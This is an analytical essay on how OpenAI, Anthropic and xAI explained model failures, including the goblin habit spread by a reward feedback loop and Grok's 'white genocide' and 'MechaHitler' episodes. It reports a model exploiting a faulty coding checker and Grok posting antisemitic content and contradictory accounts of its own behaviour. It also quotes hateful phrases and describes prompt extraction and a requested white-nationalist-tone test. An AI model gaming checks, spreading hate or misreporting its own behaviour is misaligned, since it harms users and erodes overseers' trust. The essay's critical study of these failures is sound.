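OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. The company explained the spread as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins, so the model writes more answers with goblins in them. Engineers reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate examples. A model trained on those examples becomes more inclined to mention goblins, and its answers may become examples in turn.

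The loop would explain why GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, mentioned goblins even though it never had the Nerdy personality. It mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. When staff searched its fine-tuning examples, they found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. They also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

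OpenAI gave no figure beyond "many" here, and didn't show how many of the examples came from answers that the Nerdy reward had favored. It also left unclear whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included that reward. If it did, the model could have picked up the habit without any reused examples.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to running an outside test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using the same system prompt each time, and then tested the models with other prompts. In one set of runs, averaged over three training prompts, the model mentioned goblins in 63.8 percent of answers with the prompt it had been trained on and in 0.4 percent with others.

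They then repeated this with a model they had first trained on goblins with no system prompt. That first round alone brought goblins into 46.4 percent of answers under the other prompts, and the second round, under the special prompt, raised the figure to 68 percent. So training under a special prompt spread the habit to other prompts a good deal when the model had already learned it without a system prompt, but hardly at all in a fresh model.

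This fits the loop OpenAI described, if the reused examples taught the model to mention goblins outside the Nerdy personality. It also suggests that reusing those examples mattered more than the reward's effect spreading directly beyond that personality. But Zhao and colleagues used imitation to teach their models to mention goblins, whereas OpenAI's problem began with reinforcement learning, and their models are far smaller than GPT-5.5.

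How far a trained habit spreads beyond its original prompt also depends on the habit. Zhao and colleagues found that goblins were 62 percentage points more common with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt than without it. The gap for cheating on coding tests was 18.5 points, because the cheating spread more. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model prompted to act as a Python programmer learned to exploit a faulty checker. It still cheated in more than half its answers when a different prompt told it not to. The researchers cut the cheating to 0.2 percent or less by penalizing changes in how the model behaved without the programmer prompt.

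### The test that would settle it

OpenAI could test its explanation by retraining the model without the Nerdy reward, changing nothing else, and counting mentions of goblins in its answers to ordinary questions. Testing the feedback loop as well would take four training runs.

| Nerdy reward | Model's answers reused as examples | Goblins outside Nerdy, if OpenAI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Most common |
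| Yes | No | Less common |
| No | Yes | Near the old level |
| No | No | Near the old level |

If goblins became more common in the third run, the reward could not be the main cause. Four full runs of a leading model would be far too expensive for this purpose, but a smaller model might be enough.

OpenAI's repair resembles this test, except that the company made two changes at once. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, outsiders won't know which change was responsible. They may not even know whether the models still have the habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

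### What the post left out

OpenAI never said what proportion of answers mentioned a goblin. A rise of 175 percent could take the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100. If OpenAI counted each response at most once, the published shares imply a maximum overall rate of about 3.7 percent, which would require a goblin in every Nerdy response. The true rate was presumably far lower. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both how many responses contain an expression and how many contain it without good reason, since some users ask about goblins.

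The company must have had the counts, because it needed them to calculate the shares. It is unclear what it gained by withholding them, since a low rate would have made the fault look smaller.

The missing history of the reward matters more. OpenAI didn't say when it added the Nerdy reward to its training, and it conceded that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. If mentions of goblins were already increasing before the reward existed, something else started the increase. OpenAI also didn't explain how the reward worked, or why it favored answers with creatures in them. Mother Jones wrote that human evaluators had ranked the playful answers higher, but OpenAI didn't say in its post whether people or another model did the scoring. OpenAI ended its inquiry at a component that engineers could delete, as investigators in other industries also tend to do.

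OpenAI also did not explain why its November check had not led to the cause. If the Nerdy reward was already affecting GPT-5.1, sorting the goblin mentions by personality would probably have pointed to it months earlier, possibly before GPT-5.5's training began. A few extra mentions were easy to dismiss among the complaints about a new model. OpenAI does admit in its post that staff had seen them, but it doesn't say whether anybody looked further.

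The post appeared after outsiders had found OpenAI's workaround, an instruction in Codex telling GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction was in a file that OpenAI had itself published on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day Wired published an article about it. OpenAI did not immediately answer Wired's questions, according to Mother Jones, but Altman joked on X that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". The post followed the next day.

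Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) treats the post as a response to all the talk. The timing supports that, though OpenAI can hardly have done the whole investigation overnight, since it had retired the personality in March. The post describes the instruction and includes a command for removing it, but doesn't mention that the public had found it first. Anyone following the story already knew that, so the omission wasn't convenient for OpenAI, but it does leave open whether OpenAI would have published its findings if nobody had asked.

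### Whether candor came easily

OpenAI had little to lose by explaining the goblins. Nobody had been hurt, and the company could call the habit "delightful or annoying" depending on taste. ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 was much riskier to explain, and OpenAI published no comparable breakdown of which reward had favored it and by how much.

The difference could have an innocent explanation. A word search can count mentions of goblins, but someone has to judge whether praise is excessive. OpenAI also said the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behavior, which it presumably lacked a year earlier.

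Mother Jones used the disclosure to criticize OpenAI for seeking lighter regulation while it was still learning how its models worked. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an online essay, connects the episode to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal in ways nobody intended. The essay calls the goblins the cleanest evidence yet for the mechanism behind such arguments. They are good evidence that a reward can teach something its designers didn't want, but not that a model would go to extremes to get it.

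### Anthropic's three bugs

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published detailed evidence about a failure in its chatbot Claude, which intermittently gave worse answers in August and early September 2025, annoying users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the failure to three bugs in the software that runs the model.

One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but after a routine change it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. These figures show how common the fault was among requests and among users, which OpenAI's goblin figures don't show. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

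The hardest bug to find affected how Claude chose each word. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most likely word. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for Anthropic's chips. Anthropic published a short piece of code that reproduces the error on those chips but gives correct results on ordinary processors, which an outside engineer with the right equipment could run.

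Anthropic also admitted that it couldn't reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4 and that its own tests had missed what users were reporting. Readers still have to trust the company on some points, because the percentages come from its own records and outsiders can't use the post to check its claim that it never lowers quality when demand is high.

A developer can evidently be open about an embarrassing fault even when it isn't funny, since Anthropic explained Claude's bugs. But the cause of those bugs was easier to prove than the cause of ChatGPT's goblins, because Anthropic's engineers could test the code without retraining Claude.

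## Grok in early 2025 and the unauthorized prompt changes

A faulty system prompt should be the easiest kind of cause to prove, because the developer can publish the offending line and anyone with access to the model can add it and test the result. In early 2025 xAI twice blamed the prompt for the behavior of Grok, the chatbot that people on Musk's social network X can summon by tagging it under a post. Both explanations were probably accurate but incomplete. xAI never published the line it blamed for the second and more serious episode, in May.

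### The instruction to ignore Musk's critics

Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot. In February 2025, the new Grok 3's answers were naming him and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. On 23 February, screenshots from an X user known as Wyatt Walls showed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

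Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He wrote in a post that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Latin Times, 2025). He added that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

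The line explains Grok's evasiveness well, since users could read it and it described what Grok then did, but it explains less about the following weeks. xAI said it removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. When Fortune then asked Grok about Musk, it replied that he did amplify disinformation but was "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism at all, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had adjusted the model in some other way. That is possible, but Grok's answers also depend on what its searches find, and the news had changed by then. When someone asked xAI to be open about any other controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

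Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", because xAI let users see its prompts. In February, users could see them only by extracting them, which the company didn't try hard to prevent. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025) points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

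The employee's previous job at OpenAI explains very little, because xAI had hired this person and provided the access, and anyone else with that access could have written the same line. Musk was feuding with OpenAI at the time, so mentioning the job made a lapse at xAI sound partly like a rival's fault.

### South Africa in every reply

On 14 May, Grok began talking about South Africa to people who had asked about other things. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered, then added a paragraph about claims of "white genocide", according to Fortune (2025). The claim is that killings of white farmers in South Africa amount to a racial extermination campaign. Courts and officials there attribute attacks on farms to general crime. Grok raised the same subject when other users asked about a wrestling match or a baseball player's statistics.

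The replies had apparently stopped by Thursday, and many had disappeared from X, according to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*. xAI explained itself that night, nearly two days after the change, in a statement reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI wrote that at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". It said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and "core values". xAI also said it had investigated thoroughly and found that the change had circumvented its existing code review.

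The company made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

### How one line can reach every answer

The system prompt comes before every conversation, so the model predicts a reply that suits both the prompt and the question. A person told by a boss to treat a claim as true would wait until the claim came up, but a model may not. It has learned to give the system prompt great weight, so an instruction that doesn't specify when it applies can affect every answer. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said of a later Grok failure that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts",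 according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The way people use Grok on X probably made this worse. They often tag it with a question as short as "is this accurate?", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). If the prompt contains a disputed claim, the model may interpret "this" as that claim. One reply fits this guess well. When a user asked whether details about a baseball pitcher's pay were accurate, Grok replied that "the claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly debated" and didn't mention baseball.

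Grok kept raising the claim of white genocide but often expressed doubt about it. In a reply about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, it said that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. This also suggests that the cause was a line added to the prompt, which can change the subject of every answer within minutes while the model's training still influences what it says about that subject. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* that it isn't easy to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. He thought a subtler change to the model would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

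The timing also fits a prompt edit, which can take effect with the next reply and be reversed just as quickly. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that on 13 May, the day before the change, people asked Grok about a video of white crosses that supposedly marked murdered white farmers, and it correctly told them that the crosses stood for farmers of any race. A day later Grok was raising the subject unasked, and within hours it had stopped.

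An abrupt start and stop doesn't prove that the prompt was responsible, though. A company can spend weeks preparing a retrained model, then switch to it and back almost instantly. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that the prompt was one possibility, but that extra training could also have gone wrong and made Grok overuse a new pattern. He recalled a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately altered to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever people asked. Changes to the model itself can therefore cause irrelevant replies. The prompt is still the likelier explanation, because it is the simplest, xAI had just had a similar problem with a prompt, and the company admitted to it even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation.

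Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC got the same kind of reply from Grok during the episode. This confirms that the screenshots were genuine, but it doesn't test the cause. Testing the cause would require adding a suspect line to a normal prompt, asking a hundred unrelated questions, and repeating them without the line. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Without xAI's exact wording, a failure to reproduce the behavior would prove little, since the experimenter might have used the wrong line.

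### Grok's explanations of itself

Reporters and users also asked Grok what had happened, and its answers contradicted one another. Grok told some people that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide claim as real. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim. In another reply, it attributed the behavior to a glitch that gave some training data too much weight. After xAI's statement, it wrote that "some rogue employee at xAI" had tweaked its prompts without permission. xAI hadn't used the word "rogue" in its statement or said outright that an employee was responsible.

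A chatbot has no access to its developer's email, record of edits or reasons for a change. It generates an explanation as it does any other answer, by writing what plausibly comes next, and the wording of the question can lead it to blame someone in particular. Grok could also search X, where people were already speculating about the cause. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* notes that in one conversation Grok cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it, so a reporter who quotes such an answer may be repeating other reporters' claims.

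When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk, Grok replied that it highly doubted it, because the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". This is a reasonable argument, but it adds nothing to the evidence because someone who knew nothing about xAI could have made it.

A chatbot's copy of its own prompt deserves more weight than its theories about its behavior, because the prompt is part of the text it is working from. Babuschkin confirmed that Walls's February screenshots were accurate. In May, Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got Grok to print what it called its instructions word for word. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the instructions were to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this view "even if the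 query is unrelated", but warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter.

That wording would explain the replies perfectly, but the close fit is also a reason for caution. A model asked why it keeps changing the subject can easily generate a false instruction to do so. The best check would have been to extract the prompt in several separate conversations while the change was live. Identical wording each time would have been good evidence that the prompt was real, since invented text tends to vary. xAI could still confirm or correct Tufekci's version.

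### What xAI disclosed the second time

xAI's formal statement in May revealed less about the change than Babuschkin's casual posts had in February.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | An unnamed employee, formerly at OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| What the line said | Users published it and xAI confirmed it | "A specific response on a political topic" |
| Why the person made it | They thought it would help | Not disclosed |
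| How it got past review | Reviewers missed it | It circumvented the review |
| Whether Musk was involved | xAI said no | Not mentioned |

xAI had good reasons not to name the person, who might have faced harassment. But it could have given the person's role and the access that came with it without identifying anyone. A senior engineer who used an emergency override and a junior one who found an unlocked door would call for different repairs. Engadget noted that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. Employers often keep discipline private, and a blameless postmortem would leave it out anyway. A blameless postmortem would, however, explain how the company's systems let one person change what Grok told the public, and xAI's statement didn't.

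The wording of the line is the hardest omission to defend. xAI must have known the wording, since it described the line's effect and had to find the line to remove it. Publishing it would not have violated anyone's privacy and would hardly have compromised security, since the line was no longer in use and xAI promised in the same statement to publish its prompts. xAI's description, "a specific response on a political topic," could fit an instruction to promote the genocide claim or one to debunk it. If the line told Grok to promote the claim, the vague description spared xAI an embarrassing quotation about a claim its owner had himself spread. If the line was a clumsy attempt at balance, publishing it would have helped xAI, so the company's silence is weak evidence that the line promoted the claim.

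xAI gave the time of the change but not of its removal, which leaves another episode unexplained. On Thursday 15 May, Grok said it was skeptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder thought that this might be a side effect of the May instruction, which reportedly also told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. If xAI had removed the line on Wednesday, the Holocaust reply came too late for that explanation. The company didn't clarify whether the two were connected.

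### The match with Musk's opinions

Musk, who was born in South Africa, had long promoted the claim that white people there were being exterminated. The day before the change, he had shared the video of the crosses with the comment "So many crosses", and Grok had contradicted the video's message when other users asked. The subject was also in the news because the Trump administration had just resettled a group of white South Africans as refugees. The February line had protected Musk from criticism, so within three months someone had twice edited Grok's prompt on a matter he cared about.

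This match can't have come from Grok's ordinary training, since Grok often disagreed with Musk, for example on immigration and transgender issues, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out. Somebody at xAI had presumably chosen the subject, but the match doesn't show who. Musk could have ordered the change, or an employee could have seen Grok contradict him and tried to help, as happened with the February edit if Babuschkin's account is true. A disgruntled employee could also have written a deliberately clumsy line to embarrass Musk. Any of these changes would have produced replies about South Africa.

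The case for Musk's involvement rests mainly on motive and past conduct. Gizmodo, which openly suspects him but admits it has no proof, recalls that in 2023 he got engineers to change Twitter's algorithm after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got 29 million views and his own got 9 million. This makes it easier to believe that he intervened in Grok, but it isn't evidence of what he did on 14 May. The time of the change doesn't settle the question either, because it was the middle of the night in California but 1:15 pm in Qatar, where Musk was about to land with Trump's delegation.

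xAI denied Musk's involvement in February and said nothing about it in May, although people were asking. The difference is interesting, but a company may avoid a question for many reasons, including a lawyer's advice. Evidence of his involvement would be something like a message from him, a log entry or the testimony of someone who made the change, and none of these has become public. Nor has xAI published anything that clears him.

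A chatbot can also come to match its owner's opinions without anyone ordering it to, so a match between Grok's views and Musk's isn't necessarily a sign that he gave instructions. In July xAI admitted that a later model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views when people asked for its own, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). That can't explain the May incident, in which xAI said the prompt had directed the response.

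### Whether "unauthorized" names a cause

The words in Grok's prompt produced the replies about South Africa, and they would have done so even if the change had been approved. Calling the change "unauthorized" identifies a breach of procedure in how the line was added, but explains almost nothing about Grok's behavior.

The breach of xAI's review process was still a contributing cause, because a second reader might have blocked the prompt change. A simple test might also have prevented the failure. Riedl told 404 Media that if the prompt was at fault, xAI had released the change without enough testing. An engineer who asked the altered Grok a dozen questions about baseball and kittens would probably have noticed the problem. xAI's statement mentions the missing review but not the lack of testing, and a reviewer who only reads a prompt can easily fail to predict how the model will respond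 to it.

Whether a change was "unauthorized" also depends on who can approve one, and xAI didn't say who can or whether its owner, Elon Musk, has to follow the review process. An order from Musk could count as authorized because he runs the company, or as unauthorized because it skipped the review. The statement doesn't rule out anyone, though readers are likely to picture a rogue employee.

### What the three promises could prevent

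The second promise came closest to addressing the cause. But xAI already had a code review process, and an unapproved change had reached users in February despite it. xAI didn't say whether the "additional checks" would be a written rule or a software lock that blocks any prompt from going out until a second person approves it. The lock would be much harder to get around, since a written rule works only if people follow it.

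xAI kept the first promise, at least in form, by publishing the prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X in a GitHub collection. But in July Willison pointed out that staff updated the collection by hand. A copy updated this way shows the prompt xAI intends to use. Someone who secretly adds a line to the live prompt has no reason to add it to the public copy, so the May change probably would never have appeared there. Willison recommended updating the collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, so that the public copy always matches the live prompt.

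Published prompts also don't show changes to the model's training. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta asked companies to also disclose training changes they make in response to the news or an executive's wishes. She thought xAI's plan might be a good step, or might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

Round-the-clock monitoring can catch a bad edit sooner, though it can't prevent one. In May, users and journalists were publicly documenting Grok's replies while it was still posting them, so a person reading its output could have spotted the problem within minutes. Less than two months after xAI made the three promises, Grok was praising Hitler on X. The instructions xAI blamed included a sentence that Willison couldn't find in the published history of its prompts.

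## Grok from July 2025 and the code update

After Grok praised Hitler on X on 8 July 2025, xAI published a much more specific postmortem than it had in May. The company printed the instructions it blamed, gave the hour when they reached the bot, and identified the most harmful lines. It attributed their return to outdated code. This explanation fits the worst posts well. But Grok had repeated the old slander that Jews run Hollywood before the code changed, and xAI had just deliberately given the bot a line very similar to one it blamed.

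### From the announcement to the pause

Musk spent much of June complaining that Grok was too left-wing. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" over an answer that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR points out that the answer was correct. On 21 June he asked people on X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" for xAI to use in training. Czopek reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Some people offered Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

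On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, one X user said films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and another asked what there was to know. Grok's suggestions were anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. A user then asked whether a particular group was putting these themes into films, and Grok replied that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at the major studios. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes the exchange. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, according to eWeek.

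At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to Grok's published system prompt, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if those claims were well substantiated.

On 8 July, Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Cindy Steinberg, the name on a troll account that had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", a phrase that antisemites use when they see a Jewish name. NPR found what appears to be the video the screenshot came from, posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the flood. The woman in it seems to have had nothing to do with the account.

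A user then asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler and, when someone asked why, described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a version of Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Grok used one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a Senate task force's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both parties signed.

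xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 pm Pacific time. The next day it released a new model, Grok 4, which it had already planned to do.

### The revived instructions

xAI published its full explanation on 12 July, with an apology for "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI had updated "an upstream code path", meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update added a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that a company has retired but not deleted. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said that its other Grok services had not had the problem.

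The company listed eleven revived instructions. It said it had found the main causes through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the fault disappears. Willison also quoted the three lines the company blamed.

One instruction told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This permits rudeness, but it also describes a character, and the model writes what such a character would plausibly say. People who describe themselves this way online often go on to insult someone.

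Another instruction was for Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. This helps when someone writes in Portuguese or makes a joke, but in a thread full of neo-Nazis, it means reflecting their tone. Grok's own replies also become part of the thread, so one hateful answer makes the next more likely.

The last instruction was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post already said. A refusal would not sound human or engaging. The ban on repetition may also have made matters worse, though xAI didn't say so, because a bot that matches a hateful post's tone and can't restate its content has to add something of its own.

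xAI's July explanation was an improvement on the one in May, when it withheld the wording of the prompt change and said only that it called for "a specific response on a political topic". Ablation is also the right method for testing which lines caused the behavior. But xAI published no results from its experiments, such as how often Grok produced hate speech with and without each line.

### How well the timing fits

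Before the pause, Grok worked under three different sets of conditions. This table gives them in Pacific time.

| Period | Published "politically incorrect" line | Revived instructions | Notable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 July to Sunday 4 pm | No | No | Jewish executives dominate Hollywood |
| Sunday 4 pm to Monday 11 pm | Yes | No | No reported praise of Hitler |
| Monday 11 pm to Tuesday 3:13 pm | Yes, until xAI deleted it on Tuesday | Yes | Praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler", "every damn time" |

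The second period supports xAI's explanation. For about 31 hours, Grok had the published line without the revived instructions, and the reported praise of Hitler came only afterward. The behavior also seems to have stopped when it should have if the explanation is correct. On Wednesday morning, The Forward asked Grok the question it had earlier answered with "Adolf Hitler." This time Grok named Nelson Mandela and listed Martin Luther King Jr. among the other contenders.

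These comparisons are imperfect, though. The Steinberg thread attracted many users on Tuesday, and neo-Nazi accounts were soon goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, so some of the difference between Monday and Tuesday may come from what people asked. By Wednesday, xAI had also said it was banning hate speech before Grok posted, so a filter could have improved the posted answers even if the model still tended to generate the same replies.

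The hand-updated public record of Grok's prompts is also an uncertain guide to when each line was live. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the record lacks the line about offending people. That may be because xAI retired the instructions before it began publishing prompts in May.

The Hollywood reply is harder to reconcile with xAI's account. Axios dates it to 5 July and The Forward to 6 July, both before the revived instructions, and The Verge also puts it before xAI published the new line. Musk's "improved" Grok may already have included changes to the prompt or the model that nobody outside xAI could see. The question was leading, and a single reply can't show how often Grok would have given that answer, but it does show that Grok could bring up an antisemitic stereotype without the instructions xAI later blamed.

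Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council gave a different reason to doubt the timeline. According to Axios, he pointed out that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and said this wasn't new. An hourly count of the phrase would show whether it became more common at 11 pm on Monday. X has the timestamps, but it deleted many of the posts, so outsiders can no longer make a full count.

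### Posts that users did not ask for

xAI wrote that the revived instructions had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The historian Angus Johnston objected that, in one widely shared thread, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself. Nobody had posted anything bigoted before it did, and several users had argued with it. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

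Zahn (2025), in *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed*, describes another exchange, in which a user asked Grok whether any individuals controlled the government. Grok answered that one group was overrepresented "way beyond their 2% population share", and mentioned Hollywood, Wall Street and Biden's cabinet. Jews make up about 2 percent of Americans. The question could have been bait, but it contained no hate speech for Grok to echo.

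The Steinberg reply is a mixed case. The troll account's post was vicious, but it wasn't antisemitic. Grok supplied the remark about the surname.

Copying the tone of a post therefore can't explain all of the antisemitism. The instruction to reply "just like a human" explains more of it. Training on X exposes a model to what hostile users write in response to a Jewish name, so a reply in their style might well include the meme. But this explanation requires the model to have learned the meme in training, which would mean the failure depended more on the underlying model than xAI suggested.

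### Musk's two other explanations

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July, the same day as xAI's account, that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the model before a company adapts it for a product.

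These explanations can all be partly true. The code update could have triggered the failure, because the revived instructions would have made Grok more willing to match the tone of a thread. Users set much of that tone, and during training Grok had already learned the stereotypes it repeated.

xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is probably true in the narrow sense that nobody changed the model on Monday night. But if the training had filled the model with garbage, as Musk wrote, the model contributed to the failure, and deleting a few instructions couldn't fix that.

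In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said a change in training was a more likely cause than one line of the prompt. He was talking about the published "politically incorrect" line, before xAI had disclosed the others, so his doubts don't apply directly to the whole set of revived lines. He also thought Musk had a point about manipulation, but that manipulation didn't fully explain Grok's posts.

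CNN found evidence for excessive compliance in Grok 4, which xAI released after the pause. A correspondent asked it to adopt a white nationalist tone and say whether people should be careful around Jews. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* reports that it produced a rant about Jewish string-pullers. CNN repeated the test several times over several days, and by Sunday Grok 4 had stopped answering that way. The user had to request the tone, so this was a milder failure than bringing up the subject unasked. But xAI had already removed the revived instructions from its bot on X, and its new model still adopted the tone on request.

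All three explanations also move attention away from current decisions at xAI by placing the blame on old code, on users (as Microsoft did with Tay) or on the internet. But xAI wrote the instructions, chose the training data and decided how compliant Grok should be. Business Insider had seen internal documents that told the people who labeled xAI's training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". The documents show that the company had tried to shape the model's politics through its training as well as its prompt, though they don't show that the labeling made Grok antisemitic.

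### What xAI did not mention

xAI's explanation left out the published "politically incorrect" line, which the company had deliberately added on Sunday and deleted on Tuesday during the scandal. xAI instead blamed revived lines, one of which was nearly the same. By mentioning only the revived version, xAI made the episode look like a software maintenance accident, unrelated to what Musk had been demanding since June.

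xAI knew about both lines and benefited from mentioning only one, so the omission was convenient. It can't have hidden much, because the press had already quoted the deleted line. xAI's experiments may have shown that the deleted line was harmless, but if so, the company had a good reason to report that.

The line was soon back in Grok 4's prompt, where Willison (2025), in *Grok*, was surprised to find it on 11 July. It was still there after xAI made further changes on 15 July, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. Evidently xAI either considered it safe or wanted it enough to accept the risk.

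The company also didn't say when it had last used the revived instructions. If Grok had once run on them for weeks without praising Hitler, they couldn't have caused the failure by themselves. Something else must have changed, perhaps the model, the rest of the prompt or the people using it. At least one instruction was fairly recent, since the revived set told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" and a prompt from May had contained similar advice, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

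xAI also didn't explain why testing didn't prevent the failure. It said that it normally tests a new model before connecting it to the bot on X, and tries the bot's prompt against the range of personas found there. Those personas include neo-Nazis, so either the tests missed what Grok would say to one, or xAI didn't run them because it was changing the code and not the model. It said afterward that it had added "pre-release processes", which suggests that it had found a gap, but it didn't describe the processes.

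The response was also slow for a company that had promised in May to monitor Grok around the clock. xAI said that it noticed the replies on Tuesday morning and began investigating immediately, but it didn't switch the bot off until 3:13 pm, at least three hours later. It attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", which implied that users were at fault.

### An experiment with Grok's old prompts

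xAI published the revived instructions, so anyone could give them to another company's model, along with the Steinberg thread, and see whether it also praised Hitler. No one seems to have tested this systematically.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes an experiment by The New York Times. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times.

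With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the edits had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

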